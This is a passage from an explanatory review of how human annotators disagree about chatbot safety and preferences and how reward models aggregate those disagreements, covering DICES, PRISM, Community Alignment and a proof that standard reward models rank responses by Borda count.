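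The findings on age are the least reliable. Homan and colleagues report in one place that older annotators gave fewer "safe" verdicts, and in another that younger annotators were more likely to say "unsafe". The annotators' reported ages also differ between the published papers. The dataset paper counts 49 members of Generation Z among the final 104 annotators, while *GRASP* counts 34.

A larger dataset gives firmer evidence. Prabhakaran and colleagues applied the same method to 4,554 social media posts that 4,309 people from eight world regions had rated for offensiveness. Annotators in North America, Western Europe and sub-Saharan Africa agreed with others in their own region 22% to 36% more than with people elsewhere, and these results remained significant after the correction. Annotators from the Indian and Chinese cultural regions showed almost no such difference. So the region a developer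 recruits from probably matters, at least for judging offensiveness, even where the team's gender balance would make little difference.

### How much a person's group predicts

The best reason not to read too much into these results is that even people in the same group agreed little with one another. On a scale that runs to 1, agreement in the table was 0.187 between two men, 0.160 between two women, and 0.175 between a man and a woman. A man's verdict therefore predicts a woman's about as well as another woman's does. Latine women agreed with one another most, but their figure was only 0.238, so a developer who hired one of them to represent the others would mostly get her own opinion.

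Alpha may exaggerate the disagreement. Prabhakaran and colleagues note that their other measures showed much higher agreement, and that alpha may overcorrect when one verdict is twice as common as the other. This affects the measured level of agreement but doesn't mean that men and women differ more.

The analysis by Homan and colleagues gives a rough estimate of how much variation demographics explain. A model based only on which annotator judged which conversation accounted for about 59% of the variation in verdicts. Adding race, gender, age, education and the round of data collection raised this only to 60%. This small rise is weak evidence of how much demographics matter, because each annotator's level of strictness already includes any effect of their background. A better guide is the 28% that the added factors explained by themselves, or 30% when the model included interactions between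 race and the other factors.

But those figures include differences between rounds of data collection, which were the largest, probably because the last round contained more unsafe conversations. The share due to demographics is therefore presumably below 28%, and perhaps far below. Homan and colleagues conclude that demographics play "a powerful role", which seems overstated. About 40% of the variation remains after the model accounts for the conversation and the annotator's background and general strictness. This remainder includes particular people's reactions to particular conversations, as well as mistakes and arbitrary answers.

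It's unclear how much of that remainder is opinion. Ghafouri and colleagues, discussed in the first section, argue that some recorded answers express no stable preference, and they propose asking people again. None of the DICES analyses checks whether an annotator would give the same verdict a month later. Thirteen people took part in two rounds of annotation on the same 990 conversations, so a small check might still be possible. The filters for speed and repeated labels catch people who weren't reading, but not someone who reads carefully, has no view and picks an answer anyway.

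This objection weakens the case for treating every individual verdict as a value to respect, but it casts less doubt on the group differences. If people in every group sometimes answer at random, the groups will look more alike than they are. Habits that differ between groups are a bigger problem. If members of one group tend to say "safe" when they have no opinion and members of another tend to say "unsafe", the groups will appear to hold different values when they differ only in how they answer questions they don't care about.

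Other disagreements may come from the instructions. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, point out that annotators who are supposed to judge only a chatbot's response may judge the whole exchange instead. The lynching conversation could easily cause this confusion. Annotators were asked to assess the last reply, with the earlier message on screen for context. The reply is cheerful on its own and disturbing only as an answer to that message. Some of the 35 people who called it safe may have shared the values of the 61 who didn't but understood the task differently.

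Oesterling and colleagues try to separate such causes by working out each annotator's unwritten rules. They listed 483 concepts relevant to safety, such as ammunition, and had a language model mark which ones appear in each text, about ten per text on average. They then fitted a simple rule for each annotator that predicts "unsafe" when certain concepts are present and "safe" otherwise. Because all the rules use the same concepts, researchers can compare them to see, for example, whether two annotators differ only on texts that mention drugs. In DICES, they found both misread instructions and systematic differences in what demographic groups treat as unsafe.

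The rules predicted verdicts with more than 80% accuracy, but that figure is for language models acting as annotators, and people may be less predictable. The rules also depend only on whether a concept is present, so an annotator who objects to every mention of lynching could end up with much the same rule as one who objects only when a chatbot plays along with it. Oesterling and colleagues add that unclear instructions and conflicting values are hard to separate in principle, since clarifying an instruction often means choosing whose values it will follow. If Google had told its annotators to judge each reply strictly in context, it would have removed some of the disagreement about the lynching conversation, mostly by siding with the people who called it unsafe.

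### Language models as substitute annotators

Developers increasingly replace human annotators with language models, which are faster and cheaper. The usual check compares the model's labels with the majority label, which leaves out any minority view. In *ALTRA-TEST*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) propose instead to draw three human verdicts on each conversation, replace one with the model's, and see whether agreement among the three falls. They repeat this with many different draws, and the model passes if they can be confident that disagreement has grown by no more than a tenth.

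On DICES-350 the human panels had an alpha of about 0.20, so disagreement was 0.80, and a tenth of that is 0.08. A model can therefore pass even if it lowers alpha from 0.20 to nearly 0.12. This standard is lenient, since it allows a model to remove up to 40% of the panels' already low agreement. Four of the eleven models tested on text passed when each was given its best prompt: Google's Gemma-3-12B and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna.

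Omar and colleagues then ran the test separately within 13 groups defined by age, education, gender and race. Only Gemma-3-12B passed in every group, and the other three models failed among the Latine annotators. A developer who tested the models only on the whole pool would have concluded that any of the four could stand in for a human annotator, and would have missed that three of them fitted the Latine annotators badly.

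A failure here means that the test couldn't show the model was good enough, which is a weaker finding than bias. Latine annotators also agreed with one another more than any other racial group did by this measure, so any outsider could lower their agreement more. A human annotator from another group might fail the same test, but that is a reason to be careful with human substitutes too. The three failures are also harder to dismiss because the test is lenient.

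### Training on a majority vote

None of these studies trained a chatbot on the judgements it collected, so they can't show whether discarding disagreement changes a model's behaviour. Ali and colleagues did train models, using ratings they gathered in the United States and Germany. They took prompts about gender from existing tests of safety and bias, and had a model without safety training write the responses, so that some would be objectionable. This gave 1,761 prompt-response pairs, which they also translated into German. Each participant rated five pairs for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, helpfulness and stereotypical bias, on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree".

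Participants rated the same response differently in about 85% of cases, but that includes small differences, such as "agree" versus "strongly agree". The differences between groups depended on the question.

| Quality | Significant differences between groups |
|---|---|
| Toxicity | Men 18% lower than women |
| Stereotypical bias | Men 20.9% lower than women |
| Helpfulness | People aged 51 to 60 40.6% lower than people aged 18 to 30 |
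| Sensitivity | Conservatives 27.9% higher than liberals; Black participants 58% higher than White |
| Emotional awareness | Conservatives 27% higher than liberals; Black participants 44% higher than White |

The percentages come from a regression on ordered ratings, where such figures normally describe the odds of giving a higher rating, not the size of the rating. Politics and race made no significant difference to judgements of toxicity, and gender made none to judgements of emotional awareness. Which characteristics a developer needs to balance in a team of annotators therefore depends on what the team is judging. People also rated as toxic about a fifth of the responses that they themselves considered emotionally aware.

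As in DICES, members of the same group often disagreed. For toxicity, alpha was 0.38 among both women and men, and ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black participants. These values are higher than in DICES, but the tasks are too different for the comparison to mean much.

Ali and colleagues prepared five versions of the toxicity ratings to test how the handling of disagreement affects training. Suppose two of three raters "agree" that a response is toxic (4 points) and the third "strongly disagrees" (1 point).

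- Keeping everything gives the model all three ratings.
- Majority voting gives it a single "agree".
- Averaging gives it 3 points, or "neutral", which nobody chose.
- Requiring full consensus removes the response from the data.
- Keeping only the first person's rating gives it "agree" or "strongly disagree", depending on who came first.

With about three ratings per response on a five-point scale, there will often be no majority, because everyone may have chosen a different point.

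As the first section noted, keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority voting did, but it also gave the models roughly three times as much data. It would be fairer to compare majority voting with the version that keeps only the first person's rating, because both have one rating per response.

The way toxicity was measured also limits what the 53% shows. Ali and colleagues used another language model, GPT-4o-mini, to score the trained models' outputs for toxicity, and found that its scores agreed with human experts' judgements 85% of the time. The result shows that keeping disagreement produced text that GPT-4o-mini scored as less toxic, and that experts would probably consider less toxic too. But experts can differ from ordinary annotators on a third of cases, as the Google specialists did, and a model's scores can match a whole pool of annotators reasonably well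 while matching one group badly.

The experiment began with evidence that women and men see different amounts of toxicity in the same text, but used a single judge to measure the toxicity that remained. We can't tell from a lower score whether the people in the minority on each response would be happier with the new model. They might be, since their ratings stayed in the data. Or keeping every rating may have just made the model more cautious, which would suit those who see the most toxicity and annoy everyone else. To find out, researchers would have to show each version's outputs to the groups whose ratings went into it and report each group's verdict separately.

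## PRISM and Community Alignment: preferences compared across countries

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) came close to such a test without training any new models. Its 1,500 participants, born in 75 countries, talked to 21 language models and scored the replies. A pseudonymous code links each score to a profile of the person who gave it, so the researchers could work out which model one group would choose for everybody and how much people outside that group liked it.

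Participants first filled in a survey. They gave their age, gender, ethnicity, religion, education and country, described their values in their own words, and wrote instructions for an ideal AI system. They also rated how much various qualities mattered to them. Most agreed that factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness were important, with average ratings between 86 and 89 out of 100. They disagreed far more about the importance of value alignment, which had an average rating of 54, with ratings spread widely above and below it.

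The researchers then asked each person for six conversations: two about anything, two about something important to them, and two about something controversial in their community or country. Up to four models answered the opening message. The participant rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software recorded as a score from 1 to 100, and the highest-scoring model continued the conversation. This produced 8,011 conversations and 68,371 scored replies.

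PRISM includes one sample matched to the British census and one matched to the American census, plus smaller groups from other countries. But all the participants spoke English and came from the recruitment platform Prolific, and the full sample leans White, Western and educated. PRISM is therefore a better guide to how English-speaking online workers differ than to how countries differ.

### Which model comes first

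Kirk and colleagues ranked the models by imagining a person who moves from model to model and tends to leave each one for a model that beats it in head-to-head scores. The model where this person spends the most time ranks first. This method is itself an aggregation rule, and another rule might have given a different order.

The ranking depended on what people talked about. Zephyr-7B, a small open model, did well in conversations about controversial subjects but not in unguided ones, while Anthropic's Claude 2 did the reverse. Refusals may be part of the reason, since they lowered scores across all the models. Phrases such as "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions" also lowered scores, but by less. These and other features of style explained only 6% of the variation in scores.

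The ranking also depended on who was scoring. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among Americans than overall. A 7-billion-parameter Llama model from Meta fell seven places among participants in Asia, and Mistral 7B rose seven places in Africa. Some of these differences are probably due to chance. Rankings from repeated random samples of 100 participants were too noisy to separate the top ten models clearly, and PRISM's regional groups are presumably a few hundred people at most.

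Topic and identity are also hard to separate, because participants wrote their own prompts. Americans asked about abortion more often than people from any other region, and older people asked more about elections and travel. A model could therefore do badly with a group only because it handles that group's favourite subjects badly. The researchers reduced this problem by using equal numbers of each type of conversation. They also looked for prompts with roughly the same meaning, such as those in which seven religious and seven non-religious participants asked whether God exists, and found that people's preferences still differed.

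### Choosing a model for people who have no say

Kirk and colleagues used the British and American samples to simulate what happens when a few people choose a model for everyone. They drew a group at random, picked the model that the group rated highest on average, and measured how well it suited the rest. They repeated this many times with groups of 10, 20, 50 and 100 people from the whole sample, and with groups of 100 made up only of men, only of White people or only of people aged 45 and over.

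Smaller groups were more likely to pick a model that suited the population poorly. Groups drawn from one part of the population tended to leave everyone else worse off. In the American sample, for example, a group of men chose less well for the population than a mixed group of the same size.

More surprisingly, White panels seemed to choose better for the American population as a whole than representative panels did, but non-White people were worse off under their choices. One possible explanation is that White participants' favourite model was also the best on average for everyone, and White panels chose it more reliably. A developer that checked only average satisfaction would prefer the White panel and miss that its choices left non-White people worse off.

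Even the most popular model in the American sample had a 45% chance of being someone's first choice when it appeared with three others. Kirk and colleagues conclude that we shouldn't expect one model to satisfy everyone's preferences. That is probably right, but the 45% figure is weak evidence for it. A model's replies vary in quality from one prompt to the next, so even people with identical tastes would not always choose the same model. People who chose another model may also have been quite happy with the most popular one.

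### Why similar responses hide disagreement

Participants in PRISM could only choose among the replies that the models produced. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) argue in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* that the usual way of collecting comparisons misses preferences about anything the replies have in common. In their example, a user writes "I'm struggling with a loss", and some people would want a reply that draws on their faith while others would want a secular one. If every model gives a secular reply, annotators can express views about its length and tone, but not about faith.

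The same thing can happen with the car ban. Suppose the model that writes the candidate responses always produces a balanced overview, so annotators see only B and C. All five prefer B, so the dataset records a unanimous vote. It does not include response A, which three of the five would have put first.

To find out how much is missing in practice, the researchers, most of them at Meta, surveyed 15,000 people through the polling company YouGov. The samples were nationally representative, with 3,000 people each from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts, such as a request for travel advice or a wedding toast, and chose among four responses in their own language (in India, half saw Hindi and half English). One response was the default reply from Meta's Llama 3.3. The researchers selected the other three so that two expressed opposing values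 and one was balanced.

Most of the prompts tested one of two contrasts from the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll. The first is between traditional values, such as religion and respect for authority, and secular and rational ones. The second is between "survival" values, which stress economic and physical security, and self-expression. Each choice scored 0 for the traditional or survival response, 0.5 for the balanced one and 1 for the secular or self-expression one. A person's score on each contrast was the average over its prompts.

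Preferences varied widely around the middle within every country but differed little from one country to another, even though the same contrasts clearly separate countries in the World Values Survey. Zhang, Milli and colleagues suggest that the everyday, non-political prompts may be the reason. A developer that trained one model per country might miss most of the disagreement the study measured, because it was between people in the same country.

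The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 models and had GPT-4o judge which values the replies expressed. In English, almost all the models gave secular, self-expressive replies. Only 41% of people scored at least as high on both contrasts as the lowest-scoring models.

That figure is less dramatic than it seems, partly because the main analysis leaves out every case where someone chose the default Llama reply. People chose that reply 61% of the time in the United States, about half the time in France and Italy, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India. Many people were evidently content with an ordinary reply when they could have had one closer to their supposed values. With these choices included, people's scores moved towards self-expression but stayed balanced between traditional and secular values.

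Leaving them out also means that an average American's position on each contrast rests on about three choices. With so few choices, someone who picked responses at random could land almost anywhere. The models' scores average over many more prompts, which pulls them closer together. Averaging therefore explains some of the difference in spread between people and models, but it can't explain why the models cluster in one corner.

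### Negatively correlated sampling

Developers usually get candidate responses by running a model several times on the same prompt, with some randomness in its choice of words. The responses may differ in wording but express the same values. When Zhang, Milli and colleagues drew sets of four responses this way, on average only 15% of the sets contained a response that expressed traditional values, and 30% contained one that expressed survival values. Changing the amount of randomness did not reliably help.

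The researchers propose *negatively correlated sampling*, in which the presence of one kind of response makes another of the same kind less likely. It takes only a change of prompt:

1. Give a single model the user's message and ask it to "Generate four responses that represent diverse values."
2. The model writes all four in one text, so each new response can depend on those before it. After a secular reply, a second secular reply becomes less likely.
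3. Split the text into four separate responses and ask an annotator to choose the best.
4. Record the chosen response as better than each of the others, and train on these comparisons in the usual way.

The share of sets with a traditional response rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival response rose from 30% to 53%, although the instruction mentions neither.

To test whether this helps training, the researchers took the opening prompts from PRISM and made three sets of candidate responses. One came from repeated runs of Llama, one was PRISM's original mix of replies from 21 models, and one came from Llama with negatively correlated sampling. GPT-4o acted as the annotator, always choosing the response that best fitted a given set of values, such as traditional values. The researchers then trained Llama models on these choices, using DPO and other methods, and had GPT-4o compare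 the trained models with the originals.

Models trained on either of the first two sets expressed the intended value more strongly than the original models only about half the time, which is no better than chance. Models trained on the negatively correlated samples, which came from one model that had to vary its responses, did so about 70% to 90% of the time. These samples were more useful than independent responses from 21 models.

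GPT-4o chose the training responses and scored the trained models, which no person judged. It matched the researchers' own labels about 86% of the time on one contrast and 78% on the other. Using the same judge throughout makes the comparison between the three sets fair, but the comparison shows only that a model can learn to express traditional values when its training data contains them. It doesn't show whether people with traditional values would like that model better, and the popularity of the default Llama reply is a reason to doubt that they would.

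Zhang, Milli and colleagues then collected choices from real people in the same five countries. Their dataset, Community Alignment, is larger than PRISM and often includes many people's judgments of the same responses.

| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Sets of responses judged | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Share not in English | 1% | 66% |
| Median conversations per annotator | 6 | 26 |
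| Annotators per prompt | 1 | At least 10 for 2,582 prompts |
| Opening candidates | Up to four models, answering independently | Three negatively correlated responses and a default reply |

Annotators also explained their reasons for 44% of their choices. The overlap between annotators matters most for studying how to combine preferences, because an aggregation rule needs several people's views of the same candidate responses. But the method also gives more influence to the model that writes those responses. The responses it generates to represent "diverse values" determine which disagreements annotators can express, and if it never produces a response that some group would want, the data won't record that group's preference.

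### Which groups differ most

Some other characteristic might explain more about everyday preferences than country does. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, compared age, ethnicity and political affiliation. Their HUMAINE project recruited 23,404 people in the United States and Britain. Each participant chose a subject and sent the same messages to two of 28 anonymous models at once for at least three turns, then said which was better or called a tie.

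Age divided people most. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Magistral Medium, from the French company Mistral, came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. In Britain it fell from second to tenth. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the overall winner, did better with older people.

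Many of the lower-ranked models were too close to separate statistically, so small differences could move them several places. But the researchers collected similar numbers of comparisons for each group, so this should affect all three characteristics to a similar degree, and age's lead over the other two is probably real.

It is also the opposite of the pattern in DICES, where race made a significant difference to safety judgments and age did not. The tasks may explain the difference. DICES used conversations designed to provoke a chatbot, while about 70% of HUMAINE's conversations were requests for information. When HUMAINE's participants compared the models on trust, ethics and safety, they called a tie 65% of the time, presumably because the conversations rarely involved these issues.

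HUMAINE didn't test gender or education, and its statistical model adds together the separate effects of age, ethnicity and politics, so it could not detect a view distinctive of, say, young Black Republicans. The paper was also written by employees of Prolific, which supplied the participants and has a commercial interest in showing that careful recruitment matters.

The choice of groups affects what other researchers find in the same data. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) reuses HUMAINE's votes to study disagreement between groups. It focuses on ethnicity, which divided people least by Petrova and colleagues' measure.

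### What a split vote means

Group averages say little about why two people looking at the same responses choose differently. The *Diverging Preferences* study by Zhang and colleagues (a different Zhang from the one behind Community Alignment) sorted such cases by cause. Besides length, unclear requests and mistakes, which the first section described, it found these:

| Cause | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
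|---|---|---|---|
| Format | Lists or headings in a comparison of two hot pots | 20% | 32% |
| Taste | Two bean recipes in the style of "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | Simpler or more technical accounts of Schrödinger's cat | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | Whether to list ways to discipline a pet physically | 16% | 0% |
| How to refuse | Two ways of rejecting a loaded question about Latinos | 20% | 0% |
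| Whether to refuse | A video game about overthrowing the US government | 5% | 4% |
| The model's abilities | Whether to attempt a garbled sum | 4% | 4% |

The zeros for HelpSteer2 are probably due to its prompts. MultiPref includes prompts from a collection that Anthropic built to test harmlessness. Without such prompts, annotators have little chance to disagree about safety.

As the first section noted, standard reward models score split pairs much like agreed ones. To measure this, the researchers tested whether a small gap between two responses' scores could identify the pairs on which annotators strongly disagreed. They calculated the chance that a randomly chosen split pair would have a smaller gap than a randomly chosen other pair, so guessing would give 50%. The standard models' results were between 40% and 49%. They may have done worse than guessing partly because a small gap is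 also the right result when everyone thinks two responses are equally good.

The researchers' alternative gives each response an average reward and a spread, so a reply that some people love and others hate can have a middling average and a wide spread. When trained on every annotator's label, these models detected splits better than single-score models but still poorly, 62% of the time in MultiPref and 58% in HelpSteer2. They predicted which response people preferred as well as single-score models did.

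Evaluation can also hide disagreement. A language model used as a judge on MultiPref declared a winner in 74% of the pairs that people disagreed on and 73% of the pairs they agreed on. A developer relying on such a judge could not tell from its verdicts that a change pleased some people and displeased others.

Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *Position*, argue that developers should treat legitimate disagreement as valuable in itself and publish each annotator's judgements instead of a single merged label. They compare this to courts, which issue one binding ruling but record the dissenting opinions. The comparison is useful because in both cases somebody still has to make a decision. Their proposal depends on separating legitimate disagreement from error, which they concede is difficult in practice.

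Some judgements fit neither category because, as Ghafouri and colleagues point out, people may form views on the spot that change with the context. A published record of dissent would then include some opinions that the dissenters no longer hold.

### When several responses are acceptable

A split vote can also exaggerate a conflict. If a user asks when Malaysia became independent, one response might give 1957, when the Federation of Malaya gained independence, and another 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia. Annotators who must choose one may divide between the two dates, although many would accept either. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) use this example in *Hidden Consensus* to argue that forced choices can make it seem that there is a single best answer.

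They asked 20 Malaysians to judge responses to 107 prompts on sensitive local subjects such as religion, language and race. Three people saw each prompt with three responses and could accept any number of them, including none. Participants accepted more than one response in 70% of these judgements. For 79% of the prompts, at least two responses each had the support of two or more people.

The 79% reflects how readily participants accepted responses, and is not evidence that they agreed on *which* responses were acceptable. They accepted 65% of all the responses they saw. If they had accepted responses at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more with majority support. Chua and colleagues also report that picking one winner per prompt made response A look dominant, although B had more acceptances in total. But 41% of prompts had a tie for first place, and much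 of A's lead may come from how the researchers broke those ties.

The finding about individuals is more convincing. Each of the 20 participants accepted, on average, more than one response per prompt. The group was small, and being told that there was no single correct answer may have made them more tolerant. Still, someone who prefers one reply would plausibly often be satisfied with another. HUMAINE's results are compatible with this, because although people called an overall tie only about 10% of the time, they could prefer one response and still find the other acceptable.

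This changes how we might read the vote on the car ban. Suppose the three annotators who prefer the direct answer, A, would also accept the balanced overview, B, while the other two would reject A. Then all five would accept B, but only three would accept A. If the three instead found B evasive and would reject it, they would still rank the responses A, B, C, and all fifteen comparisons would come out the same. To tell these situations apart, a developer would have to ask the annotators which responses they could accept.

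## Pooled comparisons: why a standard reward model behaves like a Borda count

Developers rarely ask annotators which responses they could accept. Instead, they pool the comparisons they have and fit one reward model, which settles the disagreements even though the developers usually haven't decided how to. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that under ideal conditions a standard reward model ranks responses by their Borda count.

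The main example is a dataset that mixes two criteria. In Anthropic's 2022 project, annotators chose the more helpful response in some comparisons and the less harmful one in others. When a user asks for help with something dangerous, a full answer is more helpful and a refusal is less harmful. A reward model trained on all the comparisons has to give each response one score, and its input does not include which criterion the annotator used.

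The researchers trained three reward models, one on helpfulness, one on harmlessness, and one on both combined. They tested the models on 187 pairs of responses to prompts designed to trick chatbots into complying with harmful requests. In each pair, one response complied and the other was safe. The helpfulness model scored the harmful response higher in 52% of pairs, the combined model in 25%, and the harmlessness model in 4%. When picking the more helpful answer to an ordinary request, the helpfulness model was right 73% of the time and the combined model 68%, while the harmlessness model did no better than chance.

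The mixture was partly artificial. In the original data, most prompts in the harmlessness half were attempts to provoke harm, so reward models learned to judge responses to those prompts by harmlessness and all other responses by helpfulness. To prevent this, the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite criterion. GPT-3.5's labels matched the human labels only 63% of the time when both used the same criterion. The 25% figure therefore comes from a dataset built to hide the conflict, and a model trained on the original labels might do better.

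### Hidden context

Siththaranjan and colleagues call the missing criterion an example of *hidden context*, anything that affects an annotator's choice but is not in the reward model's input. Hidden context also includes the annotator's identity, facts that only the annotator knows, and random slips.

In one hypothetical example, a chatbot advises school students on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, an American aid programme for low-income students. A reward model trained on their comparisons gives lower scores to answers that mention the grants. The minority who need the money lose a great deal, and the data doesn't include users' incomes, which explain the disagreement.

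A response y has utility u(y, z), where z is the hidden context. The share of annotators who prefer one response to another is the share of contexts in which the first has higher utility, with ties counted as half. In the car-ban example, z is the annotator's group, and 60% of annotators are in the group that wants a direct answer. The reward model has to replace u(y, z) with a score r(y) that is the same for both groups.

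Hidden context is sometimes harmless. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that if it adds the same kind of independent random noise to every response, the fitted scores rank responses by average utility. Annotators who make occasional mistakes roughly fit this case. But the scores may not give that ranking when the disagreement depends on the response, as when one group likes direct answers and another objects to them.

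### From the Bradley–Terry loss to the Borda count

Take one prompt with a fixed list of candidate responses. Write P(i, j) for the share of annotators who prefer response i to response j, and r(i) for the score of i. If annotators compare every pair equally often, the Bradley–Terry loss from the first section becomes

Loss = − Σ P(i, j) log σ(r(i) − r(j)),

with the sum running over all ordered pairs. At the lowest point of the loss, its slope with respect to each score is zero. The slope of log σ(t) is 1 − σ(t), and P(i, j) + P(j, i) = 1, so for every response i

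Σ [σ(r(i) − r(j)) − P(i, j)] = 0,

where the sum runs over all the other responses j. The first term is the predicted rate at which i beats j, and the second is the actual rate. The fit may get individual contests wrong, but each response's predicted wins must add up to its actual wins. Its actual wins divided by the number of opponents are its Borda count.

It remains to show that a response with more wins has a higher score. Add a contest of i against itself, which counts as ½ on both sides:

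½ + Σ P(i, j) = Σ σ(r(i) − r(k)),

where k now runs over all the responses, including i. The right-hand side is the same function for every response, evaluated at that response's own score, and it rises as the score rises. More wins therefore mean a higher score, and a higher score means more wins.

The proof assumes that developers know P(i, j) for every pair, which would take unlimited data, and that they sample the pairs evenly. If some pairs come up more often than others, the fitted order may differ from the Borda order. The proof also gives each response its own free score, whereas a real reward model computes all its scores from shared parameters. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) points out that a reward that is a weighted sum of a response's features can't implement the Borda count in general. Finally, the proof needs the loss to have a minimum. It has none when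 annotators agree on everything, because wider gaps between scores always fit better, but a small penalty on large scores solves this without changing the order.

The mathematics is much older than RLHF. Halpern and colleagues trace the matching of predicted and actual wins back to Ernst Zermelo. They say that other researchers had stated the ranking result before Siththaranjan and colleagues applied it to language models. In a small simulation with two equally likely hidden contexts, Siththaranjan and colleagues found that the fitted scores closely followed the Borda count and differed from average utility.

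### Adding C to the car-ban example

If the five annotators see only A, the direct answer, and B, the balanced overview, their three-to-two vote puts A ahead by about 0.41, as the first section showed.

Now add C, the clumsier version of B. Three annotators rank the responses A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. A's win shares against the other two responses add up to 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2, B's to 0.4 + 1 = 1.4 and C's to 0.4. If we fix A's score at 0, the only scores that predict the same totals are about 0.31 for B and −1.24 for C. B now scores higher than A, although none of the five annotators has changed their mind about either response.

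| Contest | Actual share | Predicted share |
|---|---|---|
| A preferred to B | 60% | 42% |
| A preferred to C | 60% | 78% |
| B preferred to C | 100% | 82% |

The model predicts that B beats A 58% of the time, but the true figure is 40%. No three scores could reproduce all three results. A beats B and C by the same margin, which would require B and C to have equal scores, but B's 5–0 win over C requires a wide gap between them. The best compromise puts B above A and C well below A.

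The same reversal is easier to see in the Borda counts. Adding C leaves A's average at 0.6 and raises B's from 0.4 to 0.7, because B gains an opponent it always beats. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) uses the same pattern of votes, with favourite colours in place of responses, and counts 7 wins for the equivalent of B, 6 for A and 2 for C.

Training the policy can make B's narrow lead much larger. If the starting model gives all three responses equally often and the penalty λ from the first section is 1, the trained policy gives B 51% of the time and A 38%. With λ = 0.1, it gives B about 95% of the time, although three of the five annotators prefer A.

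### Broad acceptability or majority support

Some people would defend this kind of result, which *Jackpot!* calls counterintuitive. B is everyone's first or second choice, while two of the five put A last. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda count as favouring broad acceptability over a narrower majority, so it tends to select compromises and mark down polarising responses. They also report the classic criticism that it rewards blandness. A developer who wants a chatbot to avoid upsetting people might choose Borda deliberately, but few developers have done so. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) observes that preference learning can implement a voting rule even when the designers mean to stay neutral about how to combine values.

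The car-ban example also casts doubt on how well the Borda count measures acceptability. Three people keep B out of last place only because they rank C below it. If C were removed, B would be their last choice, even though they would like it exactly as much as before.

The Borda count also doesn't reliably favour the response that does people the most good. Siththaranjan and colleagues construct a case with almost the same votes. Response A has a value of 10 for 60% of people and 0 for the rest. B has a value of 3 for 90% of people and 1 for the rest, and C has a value of 2 for everybody. A has the highest average value, at 6 against 2.8 for B, and a majority prefers it to both alternatives, but B comes first in the Borda count.

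Borda also gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences. Suppose two of the three who favour A claim to like C better than B. A then comes first, with 6 wins to 5 for B and 4 for C. These two annotators get their favourite by praising a response they think is badly written. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that people who know how the training works could influence a model this way. A contractor paid to judge thousands of unrelated pairs has little reason to try, but an organised group of users sending feedback to a chatbot might.

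### Weighting near-duplicates

A language model run several times on one prompt may repeat itself in different words. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, study how such near-duplicates, or clones, affect the fitted scores. Ideally, adding a response almost identical to an existing one would give the two almost the same score and barely change the others. They prove that the standard fit does not guarantee this. An extra copy of a response makes every comparison with that response count twice, which raises the scores of responses that usually beat it and lowers the scores of those that usually lose to it.

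Their remedy is to give each response a weight w(i) that reflects how unusual it is. They represent every possible response as a point in a space, where similar responses lie close together. A response's weight is the share of the space that lies nearer to it than to any other candidate. A response far from the others gets a large weight, and two near-duplicates divide a region between them. The loss becomes

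Weighted loss = − Σ w(i) w(j) P(i, j) log σ(r(i) − r(j)),

plus a small weighted penalty on large scores. Each response is now ranked by its average win rate against the others, with unusual opponents counting for more. Procaccia and colleagues prove that adding a close enough duplicate changes these scores as little as one likes.

They illustrated the method with descriptions of Paris written by GPT-4o-mini, which also simulated three types of annotator who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. With the standard fit, descriptions that mentioned romance had the highest average score, but adding near-duplicates put art first. The weighted fit gave roughly the same averages either way. This shows that the problem can occur, but Procaccia and colleagues say it doesn't show how common the problem is in real datasets.

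The weighting would not necessarily help with the car ban. If A gets half the weight and B and C a quarter each, B's lead only shrinks from 0.31 to about 0.11. A returns to first place only if C's weight falls below one fifth. The guarantee doesn't apply here because it assumes that annotators value near-duplicates almost equally and choose between them almost at random, whereas our five annotators all prefer B to C. If they had split evenly between B and C, the standard fit would have kept A first without any weighting. C changed the result because it both resembled B and was ranked below B by every annotator.

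Near-duplicates may also split their weight unequally. In one geometric example from the paper, a newly added clone gets 39.5% of the space and the original keeps 2.5%. If C's share were that small, A would win, but if B's were that small and C had the rest of their half, B's lead would grow. The result could depend on which version of the overview lies nearer the edge of the space.

A developer therefore has to decide what counts as similar. This means choosing how to turn text into points, how to measure the distance between them and where to set the boundary of the space. Halpern and colleagues note that the guarantee holds only relative to these choices. A representation based mainly on subject matter might place "ban cars" close to "don't ban cars" and so treat opposite answers as near-duplicates. One based on style might separate B from C. Whether B and C are two versions of one answer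 depends on whether writing quality matters to the people judging them, which is part of what the comparisons were meant to measure.

### Fitting to majority labels

A simpler way to put A back in first place is to replace the votes on each pair with the majority's choice before fitting the reward model. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent projects already do this, treating the minority votes as noise.

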